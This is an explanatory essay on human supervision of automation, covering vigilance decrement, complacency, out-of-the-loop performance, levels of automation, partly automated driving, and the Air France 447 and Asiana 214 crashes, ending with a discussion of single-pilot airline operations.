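The order in which an operator deals with the drones matters too. Suppose that one of the five can survive for only 40 seconds and the others for 200. The operator saves all five by dealing with the urgent one first, but loses it by dealing with it second, although the average wait is the same. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) argues that such systems need software to help operators attend to the right task at the right time. Good advice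 about priorities would save the urgent drone here, but it wouldn't help if all five had 100 seconds, because there would be time to save only three in any order.

Designers can't rely on operators to report when they have too much to do. Moray describes an experiment by Tulga in which people worked through several queues of tasks that differed in value and duration. As the load grew, they planned less far ahead. When there was more work than they could do, their performance fell, but they rated their workload as lower than before. Moray concludes that they had begun to accept less accurate work.

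## Why people who monitor automation miss its failures

Having too little work causes problems, just as having too much does. A supervisor with one quiet drone has ample time to look at it and may still miss the moment it fails. At least four different things can go wrong, though people often blame inattention. Supervisors can get worse at detecting problems during a long watch, neglect a machine when they are busy because it usually works, or stop paying attention to the job when they are bored. All three lengthen *n*, the time needed to notice a problem. Someone who has only been watching may also have lost track of the situation, which mainly lengthens *u*, the time needed to understand the problem.

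### Long watches and rare signals

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to care, yet they missed more and more signals as a patrol went on. Mackworth studied their working conditions and then built a laboratory task that imitated those conditions (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

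In Mackworth's task, the Clock Test, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. Participants had to report the double steps. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

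*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports that detection in Mackworth's two-hour watch fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. This decline in the detection of rare signals as time on watch increases is called the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, participants also had to wait for telephone instructions, and after an hour they received a single message telling them to try harder. They immediately did much better, although having to wait for the call had made them worse overall. Mackworth told a further group to be on high alert while a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but this had no effect. The telephone call may therefore have helped more by interrupting the watch than by encouraging participants.

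The vigilance decrement is real but often modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. None of the studies was really acceptable by his own criteria, so he lowered them to have something to analyse. Few researchers had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and most had given participants very little practice.

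A person can miss a signal because they have become less able to tell a double step from a single one, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or because they want more evidence before they report a signal, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. False reports help to separate the two, because someone with a stricter criterion reports fewer imaginary signals as well as fewer real ones. False reports often decline during a watch, so many researchers have concluded that a stricter criterion accounts for much of the decrement.

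Expectations probably explain part of that shift. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes Craig's analysis of 30 published studies. Participants at first reported more signals than there were, then reported fewer until their reports were about as frequent as the signals. This pattern fits Teichner's complaint about practice. Participants had usually practiced briefly with signals far more frequent than in the watch that followed, so they started out expecting too many.

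Researchers still disagree about how much sensitivity falls. Many recent tasks are so easy that people make almost no false reports even at the start, which leaves that rate little room to fall. In the calculations, a stricter criterion then looks like a loss of sensitivity. Some researchers now attribute part of the decrement to lapses, in which the person briefly stops attending to the display. According to both 2025 reviews, the decrement is well established but its cause is unsettled.

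It is less clear how far the Clock Test applies to a control room. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Mackworth's participants also had 36 signals an hour to find, while an operator watching reliable automation may go months without a real failure.

### When the automation usually works

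A supervisor who is alert and busy can also miss a failure because their attention is on something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

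For some participants, the automated routine detected the same proportion of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant.

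Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The vigilance decrement appears after about twenty minutes, but participants who only had to monitor the automation kept catching its failures. Those with three tasks seem to have moved their attention to the two that visibly needed it. This is often sensible, but it is hard to know when it goes too far.

Complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. To show it, a researcher must know how often a person checked and how often they should have. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, but missed failures alone don't show complacency, because even a person who checks as often as the sampling rules recommend will miss some. The group whose automation varied in reliability detected more failures, which shows that more could have been caught, but extra checking may have worsened steering or fuel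 management.

The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so on its own the result is weak evidence for the common belief that people neglect a machine more as it gets better. Changes in reliability every ten minutes may simply remind people to keep checking the machine.

### Knowing less about what is going on

Some supervisors notice the failure and still respond badly. This is the core of the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which operators who must take over from failed automation perform worse than people who were working by hand all along. Slides from SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, divide the problem into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in. Operators can lose awareness in an afternoon. Loss of manual skill also contributes, but it builds up over months or years.

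Endsley and Kiris studied this problem in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose an answer, did varying amounts of the decision-making. When it failed, the participants had to decide by themselves. They took longer than when they had worked by hand from the start, and the slower participants were those with low situation awareness. According to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), the delay was shorter after partial automation than after full automation.

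Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. A driver choosing between a motorway and a back road compares distances, notices the roadworks and works out what happens if the bridge is closed. A second driver, who reads a program's recommendation to take the motorway, has the same map but no reason to do any of this. If the program then crashes, the second driver has to start from the beginning, while the first already knows about the bridge.

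Lapses in vigilance could also explain some slow responses, but they don't as easily explain why partial automation should help. A person who still has to make part of the decision gets the relevant information while doing the job.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a related effect with 12 experienced pilots in a simulator. They flew along a marked path, watched five lights and four gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. The computer found and identified each target, then either fired on it (full automation) or left the firing to the pilot (partial automation). Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they had to fire themselves, although Hancock had predicted that full automation would leave them freer for their other tasks.

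The partial condition was management by consent, in the terms used for Patriot batteries. Having to approve each shot seems to have made the pilots respond faster to the lights and gauges. But those were a separate task, and the automated trials lasted only six minutes each, so the faster responses are weak evidence about how well the pilots would have caught a mistake by the targeting computer.

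Intermediate levels of automation do not always work best. Endsley and David Kaber compared many levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). A later re-scoring of their data found that situation awareness tended to rise with the amount of automation, while manual performance after a failure was almost unrelated to the amount of automation. The benefit of staying involved depends on which part of the work the person keeps.

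### Four hours with little to do

The experiments described so far were short, and most gave people plenty to do. Real supervisors may sit through a whole shift in which almost nothing happens. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) made the task boring on purpose. Participants spent four hours supervising simulated drones that needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

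In the study MIT News describes, each participant marked out areas for four drones to search. When a drone found a target, the participant used a colour code to label it hostile or friendly, and ordered a drone to fire on it if it was hostile. The researchers filmed the participants to record when they were engaged with the screen and when they had turned away.

Participants were distracted almost half the time, and found it harder to keep their attention on the task as the hours went by. The top scorer paid the most attention, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up did well by returning to the task at regular intervals, which was enough to help the automation when necessary.

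The effect of distraction depends heavily on how a person divides up the distracted time. A third of four hours is 80 minutes. If a task comes due every 10 minutes, someone who is away for all 80 minutes at once will leave about eight tasks waiting. Someone who repeatedly looks away for one minute and back for two is distracted for the same total time, but no task waits more than a minute. If *W* is ten minutes, the second person is still a good supervisor.

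In an air-defence battery, where *W* may be 15 seconds, even a one-minute absence can be too long. The study's events were also fairly regular and part of the job, so the participants' scores are better evidence about coping with boredom than about catching a rare and unfamiliar failure. Cummings and colleagues wanted further work on how often to switch and for how long, since both people and the systems they supervise vary.

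Boredom overlaps with the vigilance decrement but is distinct from it. In the Clock Test, people could miss a signal while looking straight at the pointer, whereas many participants in the drone study had turned away from the screen and could in principle have known exactly what they were neglecting.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to catch out

Even an alert supervisor who never looks away tends to catch a smaller share of failures as the automation improves, because the base rate of failures (how common they are overall) falls.

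Suppose a supervisor checks a machine's outputs one by one. Some outputs look odd, but good outputs occasionally look odd too. It makes sense to stop the machine when

*o* × *R* > *C*/*M*

Here *o* is the odds, before anyone looks at an output, that it is faulty. *R* measures the evidence from the output's appearance. It is the probability of that appearance if the output is faulty, divided by its probability if the output is good. *C* is the loss from stopping the machine needlessly, and *M* is the loss from missing a fault.

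Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, and let *R* be how many times more likely the evidence is if the output is faulty than if it is sound. If one output in 20 is faulty, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19, and the supervisor should stop the machine whenever *R* is above 0.95, which means on the slightest suspicion. If one in 200 is faulty, *R* has to reach about 10. If one in 2,000 is faulty, *R* has to reach about 100, so the supervisor should let through outputs that look distinctly wrong.

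To turn this into a number of catches, assume that the oddness of good and faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| Faulty outputs | Number of faults | Caught | Missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 424 (85%) | 76 | 1,567 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 22 (44%) | 28 | 157 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.5 (10%) | 4.5 | 5 |

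The better machine is still much safer, because only 4.5 faults in 10,000 outputs get through instead of 76. But missed faults have fallen only about 17-fold, although the machine is 100 times more reliable. An engineer who measured the supervisor on the old machine would expect them to miss 15 percent of faults on the new one too, or 0.8 in 10,000 outputs, and the real figure is almost six times that. The supervisor's reliability depends on the machine's, so multiplying the two as if they were independent underestimates the risk.

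The supervisor in the example sees as well as ever, weighs misses against needless stops correctly, and is neither tired nor bored. If this person kept stopping the new machine as readily as the old one, they would catch four of the five faults but also make about 1,650 needless stops, and most employers would object long before there were that many. Management could accept those stops if a miss were serious enough. If a miss were 2,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the best policy would again catch about 84 percent of faults.

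People's behaviour in vigilance experiments is broadly consistent with this. When signals are rarer, people detect a smaller proportion of them and respond more slowly. The effect also lasts. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test.

Complacency would make the figures worse, because the example assumes that the supervisor looks at every output. Having fewer chances to learn would also make them worse. If one output in 2,000 is faulty, a person who checks 50 a day will encounter a fault about once every 40 days and, under the policy above, will recognise roughly one a year.

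### Does more automation make failures worse?

Experiments on this question have had conflicting results, and most are small. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree of automation as higher if the system did more within one of Parasuraman's four stages or extended to a later stage.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. They also ranked the outcomes, treating them as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, between the two rankings. If people performed equally well after a failure whether they had been working by hand or with a little automation, but significantly worse if they had been working with a lot of it, tau would be −0.82.

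More automation generally improved routine performance (average tau = 0.51) and, less clearly, reduced workload somewhat. But it generally worsened situation awareness (−0.29) and manual performance after the automation failed (−0.34). The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

The harm was clearest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. An air traffic controller who sees on a display that two aircraft will pass too close still has to work out a solution, but has no reason to do so if a program proposes "climb to 6,000 feet". This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people lose track of what is happening when they no longer have to think a decision through.

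The evidence for the harmful half of the trade-off is limited, because only nine of the 18 experiments provided data on manual performance after a failure. Five showed the expected relation, two showed none and two showed the opposite. The result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. Ranking outcomes by significance also ignores their size, so a half-second delay counts as much as a crash.

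Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object mainly to the participants in the 18 experiments. Only four experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. They compare these four with their own new experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not significantly change the operators' routine performance or workload, and their situation awareness improved by a large margin.

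Jamieson and Skraaning see little sign of a general rule across the five experiments. In routine work, airline pilots did better with more automation, the military personnel did worse, and the other three groups showed no relation between automation and performance. They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that a designer can use it to predict what will happen in a power station.

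Their nuclear experiment has no result for manual performance after a failure, the most disputed point. Only one of the other experiments with professionals has such a result. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. The nuclear study is evidence against the claim that more automation always lowers awareness, which is a serious problem for anyone who blames poor takeovers on lost awareness. But it can't show that the operators would have coped when the automation failed.

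Kaber criticised the data behind levels of automation but defended the levels as handy, and as the best guidance researchers could offer designers until someone found a replacement. He also called for more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that lacking an alternative is no reason to keep it. They also mentioned airlines that wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped those policies because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer in ways that don't fit the hierarchy.

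Missed failures are hard to study, partly for practical reasons. A failure truly surprises each participant only once, so researchers get one good observation from a crew of licensed operators before the crew starts to expect trouble. Such crews are scarce and expensive, so experiments tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. Students are cheap enough to test in large numbers, but they lack both the training that might protect a professional and the years of trouble-free operation that might make one complacent.

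For now, the trade-off is a reasonable warning about automation that selects actions, but a poor basis for predicting how much worse a particular crew will do. The averages also combine systems that can differ greatly in how much they show of what they are doing, even at the same level of automation. This could be why awareness rose in one control room and fell in several laboratories.

### Drivers as supervisors

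Partly automated cars raise the same problem for a far larger and less selected group of people. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Licence tests do not cover supervising the system, and drivers can use it every day for years.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* cites several simulator experiments in which drivers responded worse when combined steering and speed control failed. It also describes a 2018 study in which Banks and colleagues filmed people using a Tesla Model S on real roads. The researchers saw signs of complacency and too much trust, and suggested that it might be better for people either to drive the car themselves or to use one that needs no supervision.

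More recent studies are less consistent about how partial automation affects drivers before any failure. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because of this disagreement. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others had found that it demanded about as much as driving by hand. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road far more often with the system on, but this result was inconsistent too. Supervisors can show the effects found in the laboratory, but whether they do seems to depend on the car, the road and the driver.

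The timing of a takeover can also matter. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Merat and colleagues returned control to some drivers on a fixed schedule and to others once they had looked away from the road for long enough, when they were least likely to know what was in front of the car. Drivers on the fixed schedule controlled the car better.

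## Pilots as supervisors of flight automation

On most flights, an airline pilot takes over from the autopilot to land. The pilot usually chooses when to disconnect it and has several minutes to prepare. The dangerous takeovers are those the crew doesn't choose or doesn't realise it has made.

### One flight, several roles

Two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks what the pilot flying and the automation are doing, talks to air traffic control and reads the checklists. On the hypothetical flight from Lisbon to Dublin, the roles might change like this:

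| Phase | Path | Thrust | Role of the pilot flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | The pilot steers by hand | The autothrottle sets the engines | In the loop for path, on the loop for thrust |
| Climb | The autopilot follows the planned route | Autothrottle | On the loop, but selects each new altitude that the controller allows |
| Cruise | Autopilot | Autothrottle | On the loop |
| Approach | The autopilot follows headings and altitudes that the pilot selects | Autothrottle | On the loop, with frequent new instructions |
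| Landing | The pilot usually steers by hand | Pilot or autothrottle, depending on the aircraft and airline | In the loop for path, and sometimes for thrust |

The pilot monitoring is on the loop even during a hand-flown take-off, supervising a colleague instead of a machine.

When flying by hand, pilots often follow a flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pitch and bank the computer recommends. The flight director doesn't move any controls, so the pilot can follow or ignore it.

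### Checking an altitude capture

An autopilot's mode is the rule it is following, such as "hold this altitude" or "fly this heading". The flight mode annunciator is a strip of short labels, normally at the top of each pilot's main display, that shows the current modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. On many aircraft it also shows armed modes, which will start when some condition is met.

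Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and the controller has cleared it to 10,000 feet. The pilot flying selects 10,000 on the panel, and both pilots check it against the clearance. The annunciator shows a climb mode. A few hundred feet below the target, the vertical label should change to altitude capture as the autopilot begins to lower the nose. One pilot reads the new label aloud and the other confirms it. When the aircraft is level, the label changes to altitude hold. The thrust label should change too, because the engines no longer need climb power and the autothrottle now has to hold a speed.

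If the annunciator's vertical label still shows a climb mode at 9,800 feet, the crew has six seconds before the aircraft goes through 10,000. The altimeter does not reveal the problem in that time, because it would also show 9,800 feet and rising in a normal climb. The annunciator is therefore most useful for projection, the third level of situation awareness.

Barshi writes that airlines invest heavily in teaching pilots these sequences, so that they know which change should come next. Pilots need to know this because the display stays the same when a change fails to happen. He gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, which follows a compass heading, instead of switching to navigation mode, which follows the planned route. Barshi thinks the crew's failure to recognise this was probably part of the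 cause.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in and what it is trying to do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline cockpits and titled their 1995 paper "How in the world did we get into that mode?" A simple machine changes modes only when somebody selects a new one, but flight automation can also change modes by itself, either because the aircraft has reached a target or because a pilot's action had a side effect. Sarter and Woods argued that this created a new kind of error, in which a pilot who has not pressed anything goes wrong by failing to notice a mode change.

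They also thought that extra modes placed a hidden burden on the crew. Each mode gives the crew another way to do a task, but they must also know how it works, when to use it and whether it is active. The psychologist Earl Wiener had described the result in 1989, when he reported that pilots asked what their automation was doing and what it would do next.

Nearly thirty years later, in 2024, Woods and Sidney Dekker described automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong", a phrase Barshi takes up. Automation is strong if it has the authority to act on the aircraft by itself, silent if the crew can't easily see what it is doing or about to do, and wrong if its model of the world doesn't match reality. In that last case, it can work exactly as designed and still endanger the aircraft. Dekker and Woods add that such automation is often difficult to redirect, so a crew that understands the problem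 may still struggle to stop it.

The main example is MCAS, a system Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down when the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight, stopped after ten seconds, and started again five seconds later. Before the first crash, in 2018, pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

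Barshi thinks that since designers can't prevent every error, they should at least make sure the crew is alerted when one occurs. That is sensible advice, but a system can give the crew many alerts without giving them the information they need.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls of the Airbus A330. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

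| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust (the Airbus autothrottle). The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
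| 46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 92 | The other copilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling.

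The pilot flying said he had taken over, but he may not have realized how much he had taken over. In normal operation, the A330's computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a set of control rules without that protection. The other copilot read this change aloud from a display, but the BEA thinks the pilot flying may still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. If so, he did not realize that only he and his colleague could now prevent a stall.

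The other copilot similarly misunderstood his job. He concentrated on identifying the failure, and for a time nobody was checking the flight path. He did notice the climb and told his colleague to descend. The nose came down somewhat, which probably reassured him, and he went back to the failure messages. Both men had full authority over the aircraft, but neither knew enough to use it, so they were out of the loop by the convention based on time and knowledge.

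Mode confusion may have contributed to this accident, along with the surprise that accounts usually emphasise. The flight director's bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared several times without any action by the crew. When they reappeared four seconds before the long stall warning, the vertical mode was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The annunciator showed this, but neither pilot read it out. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying trusted the bars as a guide back to the cruising altitude, but they indicated a nose-up attitude when the aircraft was about to stall.

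Later the stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and it stopped when he raised the nose. This was the reverse of an ordinary feedback loop, in which the right correction stops the warning. At least twice the pilot responded to the warning by pulling up.

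In a Breaking Defense article that discusses the crash, Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, says it is unreasonable to expect people to do nothing 99 percent of the time and then leap in. This is a fair objection to many automated systems, but it fits this crew only loosely, because the two copilots had been discussing the weather for several minutes and had changed course to avoid some of it about two minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The BEA says that concentration is lower in cruise, but also that the storm had already taken up some of the crew's attention.

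Several other things contributed:

- No message told the crew that the computers had found a disagreement between the speeds, although the computers had detected it. The crew saw only the consequences, in a rapid series of messages.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and may have made that warning harder to pick out.
- The captain had not clearly said which copilot was in charge. The less experienced one was nominally his deputy, but the other soon began to lead.
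- Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

The BEA compared the crew of flight 447 with others who had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews hadn't applied the emergency procedure either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft still stayed close to the planned path. This suggests that the first few seconds on flight 447 were fairly typical, but the long nose-up input was not. The BEA could explain a sudden pull on the controls by the shock of the autopilot disconnecting. It found it much harder to explain why the pull continued, and could only list possible reasons.

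Seventeen years later, responsibility for the crash is still in dispute. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, overturning a 2023 acquittal. According to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, and contrasts the judgment with a crash report focused mainly on the pilots. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the BEA's list of factors includes the displays, the training and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

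### Asiana 214

A loud alarm sounded when the crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the automation, but the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 took over control of speed without realising it.

The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco from Seoul on 6 July 2013, in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777. The captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye, and the aircraft was too high.

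To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude is set on the panel. He had recently set 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Because he had overridden the levers in that mode, the autothrottle went into HOLD, in which it no longer moves them.

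The US National Transportation Safety Board timed the events to a tenth of a second. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long passages of its report, from which these times come:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot flying selects flight level change, and the autothrottle starts to add thrust |
| 81 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 77 | The levers reach idle and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
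| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, the target speed, with the engines still near idle |
| 27 | The speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 18 | The aircraft passes 200 feet at about 120 knots |
| 11 | A caution alert sounds at 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall in front of the runway |

Three passengers died and 49 people had serious injuries.

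The pilot flying believed that he was in the loop for the path, which he was controlling himself, and on the loop for the speed, which he thought the autothrottle was controlling. For about 70 seconds he was actually responsible for both, and the speed was falling because nobody was attending to it. He later told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on, and would take over again once he let go of the levers. This was wrong for HOLD, though it is a reasonable guess about how such a device ought to work.

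The annunciator showed the change by displaying HOLD in a green box for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed, according to the investigators in Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015). The instructor was busy with the flaps when his colleague selected flight level change, and the pilot flying didn't call out the selection. A pilot who believes the automation is holding the speed has little reason to check it. The investigators also cite research showing that people busy with manual tasks check automated ones less, as in the experiments on complacency.

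A takeover can fail even after someone has noticed the problem, as it did in the last seconds of this flight. The instructor recalled seeing the low speed at about 200 feet, 18 seconds before impact. The safety board's analysis suggests that the crew could have avoided the ground if they had added power by 11 seconds before impact. *W* was therefore about 7 seconds from when he noticed, but he took about 11 to act. He remembered thinking that the autothrottle might not be working, so he probably spent some of that time trying to understand the problem. Each captain also believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

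### A trap with a purpose

HOLD exists for a good reason. Cox, one of the investigators, explains that on older models pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and stops controlling them. But a pilot can easily assume, wrongly, that it will resume control when the hand is removed.

Some of the airline's instructors were unsure about this too, so it makes little sense to treat the misunderstanding as one pilot's failing. Investigators asked several instructors what the autothrottle would do after a sequence like the one on flight 214. Two correctly said that it would stay in HOLD. One said he didn't know, and another, asked about a slightly simpler sequence, wrongly predicted that the levers would advance again. An instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the simulator since 2006 hadn't known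 that HOLD removed the protection against low speed until Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

Switching off both pilots' flight directors might also have prevented the crash, because with the autopilot off, this would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. Asiana's crews had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. NTSB slides show that on this flight the two were never off at the same time. The instructor switched off only his colleague's, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

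The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* places the probable cause with the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. It lists as contributing factors fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and the inadequate description of that automation in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have kept protecting it. KQED reports that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

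The aircraft was descending too fast at 500 feet, with too little thrust, and the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They continued, and the safety board cited industry figures showing that crews did the same in about 97 percent of such approaches. Because most pilots who break this rule land safely, they learn to expect a safe landing when they break it.

"Strong, silent, and wrong" describes MCAS better than it describes either of these accidents. The autothrottle at San Francisco was nearly silent, but the harm came from its inaction. The A330 was far from silent, and its autopilot correctly disconnected when the data was bad. As with MCAS, the crews in both accidents had a false idea of which tasks the automation was doing.

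### The safety record

Accident reports are a biased sample of what automation does, because investigators seldom write about an autopilot that holds altitude through a storm or a warning that makes a tired crew climb. World Airline News reports that after the Asiana inquiry, the safety board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that automation "has made aviation safer", but added that "the human must be the boss".

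Flying is very safe. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024. Seven of that year's accidents were fatal, or about one for every 5.8 million of the 40.6 million flights. Automation's contribution to this safety is harder to determine because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training all improved over the same decades. Still, even the German pilots' union Vereinigung Cockpit, a critic of further automation, speaks of a trend toward greater safety through increasing automation, according to FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*.

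The low rate measures how crews and automation perform together, including on all the flights where a pilot corrected the machine and nobody had reason to write a report. Without a count of those corrections, we can't use the rate to show that the pilots are redundant or to predict what would happen if an airline removed one of them.

### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Air France 447 had three pilots and Asiana 214 had four.

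Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to examine the idea of flying with one pilot in the cockpit, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of each long-haul flight by 2025. But that year, EASA concluded from its research that current technology could not guarantee the same level of safety as two pilots. Forbes reports that a working group is still studying how far the idea could go.

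The case for smaller crews is partly economic, since airlines would spend less on salaries and training and would cope better with a shortage of pilots. Supporters also note that a 1950s cockpit might hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and that technology has replaced the last three. They add that very little happens during cruise.

Very little usually goes wrong in cruise, but flight 447 was in cruise when its autopilot disconnected. It left the range in which it could fly normally less than a minute later, and the captain got back to the cockpit after about a minute and a half. A resting colleague is therefore a poor defence against a fast emergency. If a manufacturer argued that a newer aircraft would keep flying itself when its speed sensors failed, it would also have to show that the aircraft could handle every other failure that now requires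 pilots to take over.

Unions object mainly to losing the second pilot's checks. FliegerWeb reports that Vereinigung Cockpit opposes having only one pilot in any phase of flight, because that person would have far more work in a crisis and no system could yet replace a pilot who fell ill. The union also rejects moving the second pilot to a ground station, because the data links are too slow and too vulnerable to attack.

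The accidents only partly support this argument, because two pilots missed the stall and three missed HOLD. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pilot misses one mode change in ten. If their misses were independent, both pilots would miss one change in a hundred. But pilots share training, workload and fatigue. If half of each pilot's misses have a cause that makes both miss the change, both will miss about one in 19. The second pilot then roughly halves the number of missed changes, instead of cutting it by nine-tenths. That is still a large benefit, and anyone who wants to remove the second pilot has to replace it.

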